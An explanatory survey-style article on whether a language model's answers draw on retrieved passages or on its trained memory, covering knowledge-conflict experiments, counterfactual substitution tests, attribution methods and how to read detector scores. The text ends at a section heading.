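# Telling whether a language model's answer came from its retrieved sources or from its memory

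## What does it mean for an answer to come from the sources or from memory?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can answer questions because a question is often followed by its answer. Many products built on these models, such as search assistants and tools for querying a company's files, look up passages on the user's question and give them to the model along with the question. The answer can then draw on those passages or on the model's memory, meaning the facts it learned in training, and the wording rarely shows which. The difference is easiest to see when the passages and the memory disagree, but an answer that matches the passages may still have come from memory.

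### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it, rests on one simple task: given a stretch of text, predict the next token. The trained model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

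$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Warsaw" is 2 higher than that of "London", "Warsaw" is $e^2$, about 7.4, times as probable. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything that came before, including the question and any passages.

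Training a language model produces a large set of numbers called weights. The model's parametric memory is the information it can produce from these weights alone, without a document. Models hold a lot of information this way. For example, three families of models wrote the roughly 1.3 million articles in the encyclopedia *LLMPEDIA* (2026) from parametric memory. To find out what a model remembers on a particular question, researchers ask it "closed-book", without supplying any evidence. The answers that come from memory can be wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used this method and kept the wrong answers too, on the ground that false beliefs are also stored in the weights.

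A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, so on its own it cannot take in anything newer. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey, names this as a key limitation. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), another survey, credits to Lewis and colleagues in 2020. A retriever searches a collection for the passages that best match the question, and the model generates its answer from the question plus those passages, which are called its context. In symbols, the system moves from $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ given question $x$, to $P(y \mid x, d)$, where $d$ is the retrieved text. Standard RAG leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still draw on its memory when it has the passages.

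### A passage that puts the capital of Poland in London

Suppose the retrieved passage reads "The capital of Poland is London", and the user asks for the capital of Poland. This example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran prompts of the same form on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*.

If the model answers "London", the answer is context-based, because its content came from the passage. If it answers "Warsaw", which appears nowhere in the passage, the answer is memory-based. A case like this, in which the context gives one answer and the model's memory holds another, is called a knowledge conflict. Researchers often create one by counterfactual substitution, which means replacing the true answer in a passage with a false one.

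If we change one word so that the passage reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the context-based and memory-based answers are both Warsaw, and we can't tell from the output alone where the answer came from. Ordinary documents probably resemble this passage more than the one about London, because most documents don't contradict well-known facts.

### The parts of a transformer

If the text of the answer is no help, the computation behind it may be. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes updates and adds them to that vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this stream as the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and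 positions. Leaving a normalisation step aside, the state at the last position comes to

$$\text{final state} = \text{token vector} + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{feed-forward outputs}$$

Another matrix converts the final state into logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that because the state is a sum, the logits are sums as well. A researcher can therefore calculate how far a single component's output directly raised the score of "Warsaw" over that of "London".

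Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, also called an MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the state at the current position with the states at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes a weighted mix of information from those positions into the residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues, following earlier work, describe it as a kind of key-value store in which one set of weights detects patterns in the incoming state and a matching set adds a particular vector for each pattern detected. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), studies that probed and edited MLPs provide strong evidence that they are one place where facts are stored.

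Answers from memory need attention as well as answers from context, so the two sources do not map neatly onto feed-forward layers and attention. Only attention heads move information from one position to another, and the model produces its answer at the last position. An answer taken from the passage, such as "London", therefore has to pass through attention. But a memory-based answer depends on the word "Poland", which also sits at an earlier position. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention heads extracted the stored fact from the position of the subject, here the country's name. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes attention as the reading operation and feed-forward layers as the storage, but adds that the division is not exclusive.

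### Four questions about one answer

People who ask whether an answer "came from the sources" may want to know whether it is true, whether a passage supports it, whether a passage caused it, or whether the model could have given it without a passage. The table shows how the answers to these four questions can differ for a model that answers "Warsaw" when it has no passage. The last row is for a case where the model misread a sentence about history.

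| Passage | Answer | True? | Supported by the passage? | Caused by the passage? | Available unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is London | London | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The capital of Poland is London | Warsaw | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The capital of Poland is Warsaw | Warsaw | Yes | Yes | The text does not show | Yes |
| Kraków was once the capital of Poland | Kraków | No | No | Yes | No |

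Fact-checking shows whether an answer is true, and comparing it with the retrieved passage shows whether the passage supports it. Neither requires access to the model. Whether the passage caused the answer, and whether the model could have given the same answer without it, are facts about the model and are harder to determine.

Unaided recall seems the easier of the two to test, since one can remove the passage and ask, and the test is worth running. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name any of the book authors in their test when given no passage. When such a model repeats a false author from its prompt, it has no memory of the real author for the prompt to override.

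A model that fails to answer a question closed-book may still have stored the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, from a club to the band that first played there, and from the band to the club). Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", the text that a model generates before its answer. Thinking let models recall 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

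Some of that gain does not depend on what the thinking contains. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. Recalling related facts helped further. Whether the model could have given an answer unaided therefore depends on how the question is phrased and how much the model may write first.

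These results also make it harder to separate answers caused by a source from answers that come from memory. In Calderon and colleagues' storage test, the text leading up to the missing name never contained that name, yet it was enough for the model to produce it. A retrieved passage could likewise cause an answer, in that the model would have failed without it, while the content still came from the weights.

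### Contributive and corroborative attribution

Attribution means tracing an answer to a source, but for years two research communities used the word for different things. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave each use its own name in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies a text that supports the answer. The answer may match the text exactly, paraphrase it validly, or follow logically from it (entailment). Citations ordinarily offer this kind of attribution. It does not depend on the model, because the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

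Contributive attribution identifies what caused the answer, using a counterfactual test. Worledge and colleagues wrote their main definition for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the source in question. One version of the test checks whether the answer's meaning changes. Suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without a certain document would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the original figure doesn't follow from the new answer. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the two answers mean the same thing. An appendix extends the idea to the prompt by asking what the model would have output if the source had not been in the context. That version takes far less compute because it doesn't require training a second model.

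*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on the prompt version and describes the case behind the Kraków row of the table, in which a model misreads a passage and states something false. Corroborative attribution may find nothing, because no passage supports the statement, whereas contributive attribution should identify the passage that the model misread. Conversely, a cited passage can support a claim that it did not help produce, which makes the citation post-rationalised.

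The simplest quantity that bears on cause is the context contrast, the difference between the model's output probabilities with the context and without it. On a logarithmic scale, for answer $y$, it is

$$\log P(y \mid x, d) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

The contrast should be large for "London" after the London passage, since a model with no passage gives London very little probability as the capital of Poland. It may be close to zero for "Warsaw" after the Warsaw passage, and a value near zero is ambiguous. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give an example from software documentation. A passage correctly states that the command `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a data library. If the model has already memorized that fact, removing the passage changes nothing, so the passage gets a low score, just as an irrelevant one would.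 They attribute this to two readings of "contribute": whether the text of the passage changed the response, and whether the response relies on knowledge that the passage contains. The two readings agree when the fact is only in the passage but differ when it is also in the model's weights.

### Why a user would care

Where an answer came from matters even when the answer is right, because an answer from memory does not change when the document does. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions. "Argentina" was correct from 2022 until the 2026 final, which Spain won. A model trained before that final has the old answer in memory, and a user who supplies a report of the match wants the model to answer from the report. The same goes for a corrected document, such as a revised dosage table or an amended contract, because the model may have the earlier version in memory.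 With a private document, the model may have nothing specific in memory, and an answer that ignores the document is then a guess based on what similar documents tend to contain.

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) open *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* with the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. No such rule existed, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Boer and colleagues argue that knowing the origin of the answer would have let the airline check it against official policy. The case shows why an answer's origin matters, but their account doesn't establish where the chatbot's answer came from. Their broader point, which doesn't depend on this case, is that one can ask whether a model relied on the source the user intended, as well as whether its output is true.

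Yu and colleagues note that a user may want the model to answer from memory rather than from the context when someone has planted false information in the prompt. A tool that reports which source the model used is useful whichever source the user wants, because its report does not depend on which one the model should have used.

### How to read a detector's score

Much of the research tries to build such a tool. Often it is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). If a detector scores each answer by how likely the answer is to have ignored its sources, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer that ignored its sources than to a randomly chosen answer that did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and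 perfect ranking gives 1.

A user who sees a warning needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged answers that really did ignore their sources. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all answers that ignore their sources. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the answers that ignored their sources and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 answers ignored their sources, it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, for a precision of about 30%. If 500 did, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of about 89%. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it measures only how well the detector ranks answers that ignored their sources above answers that didn't. Test sets are often balanced by design. Trinh and colleagues, for example, built theirs with equal numbers of passages from inside and outside the model's training data. A high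 AUROC on such a set is little help in predicting how many of a working product's warnings would be false without an estimate of how often that product's answers ignore their sources.

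## How do experiments set the sources against the model's memory?

Researchers write passages that contradict what the model learned, then check whether its answer matches the passage or its memory. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) automated counterfactual substitution so that this can be done at scale. The paper's models and figures are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure, and its flaws affect later results.

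### Replacing the answer in a passage

The procedure starts from an ordinary test item, which consists of a question, a passage and an answer that appears in the passage. One item asks whom the US fought in World War I, and its passage states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The steps are as follows:

1. Software that recognises names checks whether the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. Items with other kinds of answers drop out.
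2. The model answers the question with the original passage. Only items that it answers correctly count.
3. A program replaces every mention of the answer in the passage, so that "Germany" becomes, say, "Taiwan".
4. The model answers the same question with the altered passage. The reply counts as original ("Germany"), substitute ("Taiwan") or other.

If the model gives the original answer, "Germany", that is evidence of memory, because the passage no longer contains that word. Step 2 shows only that the model can answer when given the passage, not that it knows the answer without it.

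Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of substitution. The table gives their examples for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is Saint Peter.

| Substitution | Example | Where the substitute comes from | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Mary Quant | Another answer of the same type in the dataset | The basic conflict |
| Popularity | John Wayne | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | Whether the substitute's fame matters |
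| Type swap | The United Nations | An answer of a different type | How the model handles nonsense |
| Alias | Simon Peter | Another name for the same entity | Whether an edit disturbs the model without any conflict |

Their main measure is the memorisation ratio, where $p_o$ is the share of original replies and $p_s$ the share of substitute replies:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly with the original passages. With the altered passages, it gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substitute answer to 90 and neither to 80. The memorisation ratio leaves out those 80, so it is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%, although the model kept the original answer on only 15% of the questions. A model that gave 5 original answers, 15 substitute answers and 180 other replies would also score 25%, even though it gave neither answer to 90% of the questions.

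The ratio leaves out "other" replies, which were common and sometimes also came from memory. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies to corpus substitutions and found that in 47.5% of them the model had made up an answer that was not in the passage. For example, a model told that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" answered "the oiled bird" (the right answer is "The Crazy Chicken"). Because the ratio omits these answers, it can understate how often a model departed from its source. Another 20% were variants of the original or substitute answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which the scoring missed because it required an exact match. The alias test also produced "other" replies at least 15% of the time, so even a harmless edit could disrupt the model's answer.

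### What made the 2021 models fall back on memory

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5, a Google model, after fine-tuning it (training it further) to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. One version was trained on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google. Under corpus substitution, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original up to 20% of the time. Another version, trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, gave the original up to 75% of the time.

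Larger models relied more on memory. As model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50%, both on questions from the training set and on new questions whose answers had appeared in it.

Longpre and colleagues also varied the passages used in fine-tuning. They trained some models on the passage that the retriever ranked first and others on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorisation ratio. This makes sense, because when the answer is missing from the passage, a model can only lower its training error by memorising it. Training on passages that always contained the answer nearly eliminated the effect, but such passages are expensive to collect.

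An easier remedy was to train on substituted examples. Longpre and colleagues added altered copies of the training passages, equal to about a quarter of the original training set, and treated the substitute answer as correct. The table shows the memorisation ratio before and after this training, along with accuracy on unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Accuracy, unaltered passages |
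|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model lost accuracy on questions it had trained on and gained it everywhere else, as one would expect if it had come to rely less on memory and more on the sources. In the "before" figures, the ratio was 27.1% for new questions whose answers had come up in fine-tuning and 1.5% for those whose answers had not. Much of the "memory" in this experiment therefore probably came from the fine-tuning set rather than from the general text T5 had learned from earlier.

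### Several passages, only some of them altered

Most systems of the time gave the model many passages, which lowered the memorisation ratio. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based model that can read 100 passages at once. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The ratio on Natural Questions was 3.6%, compared with 14.1% for a version that trained and answered with a single passage. On TriviaQA, the multi-passage model's ratio was 8.5%.

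On Natural Questions, a model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of just 1.5% even when tested with one, so the number of passages at test time was not what mattered. The 100 passages contained the answer 88.7% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the single best passage, so the model trained on 100 had seldom needed to guess during training. This fits what Longpre and colleagues found about retrieval quality.

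Chen and colleagues then asked where the remaining memorisation came from. They separated questions by whether their answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data. With every passage altered, the ratio for questions whose answers had appeared was 4.1% on Natural Questions and 9.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 0.45% and 2.8% for the others. They concluded that this memorisation came almost entirely from fine-tuning. These rates are therefore a poor guide to general-purpose models not fine-tuned on the test's question set, and Chen and colleagues warned that their finding would not hold for models with much richer memories.

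Chen and colleagues also altered only some of the passages, which is closer to what a search engine returns. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found that Google's top ten results gave conflicting answers to about 25% of unambiguous questions. When Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They inferred that the model uses its memory to break ties.

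The original answer is still in the unaltered passages, and the model may have copied it from there, which weakens that inference. The split by fine-tuning data gives some support for this. With half the passages altered, the memorisation ratio on Natural Questions was 71% for answers seen in fine-tuning and 62% for answers not seen, so fine-tuning explains little of the preference for the original answer. That preference could come from facts T5 learned before fine-tuning, or from unaltered passages being more coherent than edited ones.

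The model seemed to rely on a few of the passages. Altering a random quarter of the passages changed about 8% of answers, but altering the quarter with the highest relevance or attention scores changed about 30%.

### Training a model to give both answers

An experimenter has to infer the source of an ordinary answer from its content. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, tried to make the model report it, by training T5 to give two answers to each question, one labelled "contextual" and the other "parametric". The training data showed the model what to do with different kinds of passage:

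| Passage | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The true answer | The true answer |
| Altered by substitution | The substitute | The true answer |
| Empty or unrelated | "Unanswerable" | The true answer |

In the 11-billion-parameter version, the contextual answer matched the altered passage 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an ordinary model trained only on original passages to give one answer. The improvement came from the extra training examples, since a one-answer model trained on the same passages did equally well. The contextual answer and the answer from memory were identical on 18.5% of altered passages. That figure was 92.5% when the training data left out the empty and unrelated passages, so adding altered passages alone did not teach the model to distinguish the two answers.

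It is less clear that the "parametric" answer comes from the model's memory. Its accuracy varied with the passage the model was given, which would not happen if the answer came from the weights alone. It was correct 31.1% of the time with an empty passage, 44.7% with an altered one and 74.9% with the original. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up hints from the altered passages.

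Sometimes information clearly leaked between the model's answer from the source and its answer from memory. When an altered passage named the founder of psychoanalysis as "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave Remak as both answers. Information leaked the other way, from memory into the source answer, when a table listed Ben Savage instead of Johnny Depp as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean* and the model answered "Johnny Depp" twice.

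Training also makes the "parametric" label less reliable. The target for that answer was always the true one, whether or not the model had known it, and a T5 model trained to answer without passages got only 27.7% of the questions right. For the rest, the model was learning to guess the true answer from whatever it had, including the passage. Having a second answer is useful, but the label on an answer does not establish where that answer came from.

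### Did the model know the fact in the first place?

The 27.7% figure illustrates a general problem with substitution tests. If a model has no memory of the answer, a substitute reply does not show that it preferred the passage to its memory. Longpre and colleagues and Chen and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly *with* its passages, so their tests probably include many facts the model never knew, which lowers the measured reliance on memory. For example, if a model knows 30 facts out of 100 and sticks to its memory on 15 of them, the rate is 15% overall but 50% among real conflicts.

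Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, first asked every question without a passage, then scored known and unknown facts separately. They point out that when the true answer is not in the model's memory, the altered passage may agree with what the model has there instead.

Separating the questions a model first got right from those it got wrong matters for some current models and not for others. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions without any context, then reminded each model of its answer, gave it a false one-sentence statement and asked again. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, adopted the false answer for 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Combining the two groups would have hidden much of its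 resistance to the false statements. The other four models showed no significant gap, and three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adopted the false answer more than 93% of the time in both groups.

A model may have stored a fact that it fails to recall when asked without a passage, so asking this way is an imperfect filter. Boer and colleagues' AttriWiki dataset isolates the passage from the model's memory instead of putting the two in conflict.

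### Implausible passages

A second problem is that the edits are often visible. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they judged 84% of corpus substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. They could identify the intended answer in 82% of the substituted passages and 91% of the originals. They judged 16% of type swaps grammatical, a low share that was deliberate.

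A program that replaces a name leaves the surrounding text unchanged, even where it no longer fits. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset that uses entity substitution to train models to follow their context, contains pronouns and abbreviations that still refer to the old entity, and sentences that say someone was born in a non-US city in Illinois. In other datasets, an unedited passage title can cause a similar error.

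Such leftover details can push a model back towards the original answer. In one of Aharoni and colleagues' altered passages, John Locke sculpts the Pietà and paints the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, so almost every detail except the name points to Michelangelo. A model that answers "Michelangelo" is using its memory, but the passage has also strongly cued that memory. The same model might well accept a false passage that was consistent throughout, which is why *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* used whole passages that a language model had written to support the false answer. Shaier and colleagues made a smaller change, blanking out the answer and having a small language model fill the gap so that the substitute at least suited the sentence.

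Some evidence suggests that mixing familiar and altered entities in a document itself makes reasoning harder for models. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on documents in which researchers had replaced between none and all of the entities with fictitious ones, while keeping each document consistent with its own rules. The models included Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious. Ordinary substitution also creates a mixture, because it changes one entity and leaves the others familiar. Some of the errors it causes may therefore come from the mixture, regardless of whether the model generally favours the passage or its memory.

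A model may also be right to ignore an absurd passage. On questions close to its training data, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a type swap had put a name where a number or date belonged. Longpre and colleagues took this as a sign that such models might be partly robust to misinformation. Jeripity Venkata drew substitutes at random from answers of the same kind, and some of the resulting statements were no more believable. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, was the father of the US senator Rand Paul. In another, the director of *Breaking Bad* was John Farrow, a film director who died decades before the series began.

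Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the context conflicts with its memory. Shaier and colleagues hold that a relevant context should always take priority, because the world changes after the weights are fixed. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters* (2025), object that this assumes every task should rely on the passage. They found that pushing models towards the context can harm performance on tasks where memory should dominate. We can measure which source a model used without settling this disagreement, but the memorisation ratio is not an error rate, because it counts sensibly rejecting the passage and failing to read it in the same way.

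Giving the substituted answer also does not prove that the model understood the passage. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East", so that the passage no longer supported "1995" as the date of the football team's last division title. When the model was given one passage with every sentence containing the answer negated, it still gave the original answer 74.7% of the time. A model that picks out any date in the passage when the question asks for one would do very well on a substitution test, even though its answers would not reflect what the passage stated.

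### Real documents against wrong memories

Counterfactual substitution usually pairs a true memory with a false passage. People who add retrieval to a model mostly worry about the reverse, where the memory is wrong or outdated and the document is right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested that case without editing any text.

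In one experiment, researchers first asked a model each question without a document and kept the questions it got wrong. They then removed cases where the document did not contradict the model's answer, such as when the answer was only too broad. A contradiction would be a model answering that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 when the document states that it was cholera. Finally, they gave the model the document and asked each remaining question again.

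Across six datasets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 3.5% on average. Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem.

Scoring explains part of the difference from earlier results. When Kortukov and colleagues required an exact match and skipped their filters, the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B appeared to keep rose from 0.4–3.4%, depending on the dataset, to 2.1–9.2%. Exact matching treats "three" and "3" as different answers, so a model that was right all along can be counted as keeping a wrong answer.

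The two studies also differed in the models and memories they tested. Longpre and colleagues used T5 models fine-tuned on the question set, whereas Kortukov and colleagues used general instruction-following models. The increase with model size did not reappear in these general models, as Llama2-70B kept its wrong answer in 2.0% of cases and Llama2-7B in 1.6%. By choosing questions that the model got wrong, Kortukov and colleagues probably selected for weak memories, many of them guesses. Llama 4 Maverick resisted more strongly on facts it knew, which suggests that this selection matters. A harder test would use facts that the model learned well but that have since changed, such as last year's champion.

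Real documents also conflict with a model's memory less often than synthetic datasets do, as Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected claims from fact-checking sites and searched the web for evidence on each. Half of what they retrieved took no clear stance or was not enough to settle the claim. Models rarely departed from what the evidence supported. In CounterFact, a synthetic dataset built from templates, 97% of the supporting evidence contradicted the memory of Llama 3.1 8B. A rate measured on such a dataset therefore can't be used to estimate how often a working system ignores its sources.

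Kortukov and colleagues found that in the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer after reading a document, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. For example, a model that first answered "Beyoncé" when asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show gave the same answer after reading that Coldplay had headlined, with Beyoncé as a guest. Depending on the dataset, Llama2-7B's wrong answer appeared in the document in 32–88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5–28% of all cases. The researchers call this effect parametric bias, meaning that a wrong answer in memory makes the model more likely to misread a document that mentions it.

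Kortukov and colleagues tested this in two ways. Blanking out the start of the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the document lowered the share of wrong answers that the models kept by at most 1.8 percentage points. It did not make the models more accurate overall, and Kortukov and colleagues suspect that some of the errors came from poor reading. Adding the wrong answer after the document, under the heading "Unrelated text", had a larger effect. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. Some of that increase may have nothing to do with memory, because a plausible name placed just before the question could mislead a model even if it would not have given that name from memory. Adding a different wrong answer in the same position would help to show how much of the increase comes from memory.

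The overlap also undermines substitution tests, because a reply that gives the original answer points to memory only if that answer is missing from the passage. When "Beyoncé" is in both the passage and the model's memory, the model could have recalled the name, copied it from the wrong part of the sentence, or done some of each. This is likely to be common with facts that change, since pages about them often mention the previous answer. Kortukov and colleagues took questions with changing answers from the FreshQA benchmark and looked up the web page given as the source for each one. The answer that a model gave from memory appeared on that page 23–34% of the time, depending on the model, and roughly half of those answers were wrong.

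## When do models follow the text they are given, and when do they follow memory?

When a single coherent passage contradicts a model's memory, most models since 2023 have usually answered from the passage. How often they do so ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the passage, the task, the wording of the question and how well the model has learned the fact. Changing a few words can move the same model from one end of this range to the other.

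### How well the model knows the fact

Models remember facts about well-known subjects better than facts about obscure ones. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured the difference with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, and tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families without giving them any passages. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. The larger models had mainly learned more about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the same GPT-3 model was right 19% of the time, and a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters was right 15% of the time.

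Mallen and colleagues then added the top-ranked Wikipedia passage to each question. For GPT-3, the passage turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. In that 10%, only 14% of the passages contained the right answer, compared with 42% overall. The passages had no planted false answers, so some of them probably led GPT-3 to abandon a correct answer from memory without contradicting it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* reports a clearer case of this. Given one irrelevant passage, Llama2-7B gave its memory-based answer 6.3% of the time and an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT mostly chose "uncertain".

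One remedy is to retrieve only when the model is unlikely to know the answer. Mallen and colleagues skipped retrieval for popular subjects, setting a separate popularity cut-off for each kind of question. The best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

Popularity is only indirect evidence of what a particular model can answer from memory. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured confidence directly, as the average probability of the tokens in the model's closed-book answer. Its 1,294 questions cover drug dosages, sports records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with a document, either unaltered or with the answer changed.

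The higher the probability a model assigned to the answer it gave without the document, the less often it adopted the document's answer. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a model is 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document when that probability is 90% than when it is 80%.

The table shows what six models did when only one of the two sources was right. The rows don't add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a third answer.

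| Model | Memory right: answered from memory | Memory right: answered from document | Document right: answered from document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus kept its correct answers much more often than GPT-4o when the document was wrong, but accepted correct documents just as often, so it was better at distinguishing correct documents from incorrect ones and not just more likely to rely on memory. A difference in knowledge does not explain the gap, because both models answered about 46% of the questions correctly without a document.

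Wu and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence to choose between its answers with and without the document. They ranked its confidence in each answer against its usual confidence in that condition, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected correct documents about four times as often.

The largest test of these effects is the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, which repeated and extended experiments that Yu and colleagues had run on small, older models. It covers 31 models from the GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023) families and the more recent Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Ministral-3 (Mistral) families. The prompts have the same form as the one about Poland and London. They cover six kinds of fact, with 47,299 prompts on capitals and about 1,900 on athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders, and official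 languages.

Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, memory-based answers about capitals were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries. Pythia-12B gave the true capital 10.9% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% for the most frequent tenth. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed no such pattern, giving the true capital 11.4% of the time for the rarest tenth and 9.3% for the most frequent tenth.

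Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and may have learned even the rare capitals well. Alternatively, the frequency estimates may not match Qwen3's training data, which is not public. A third possibility is that the prompt produced too few memory-based answers for frequency to make much difference. Qwen3-14B, which also showed no effect, gave such answers less than 3% of the time in every group of countries.

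### How plausible and coherent the passage is

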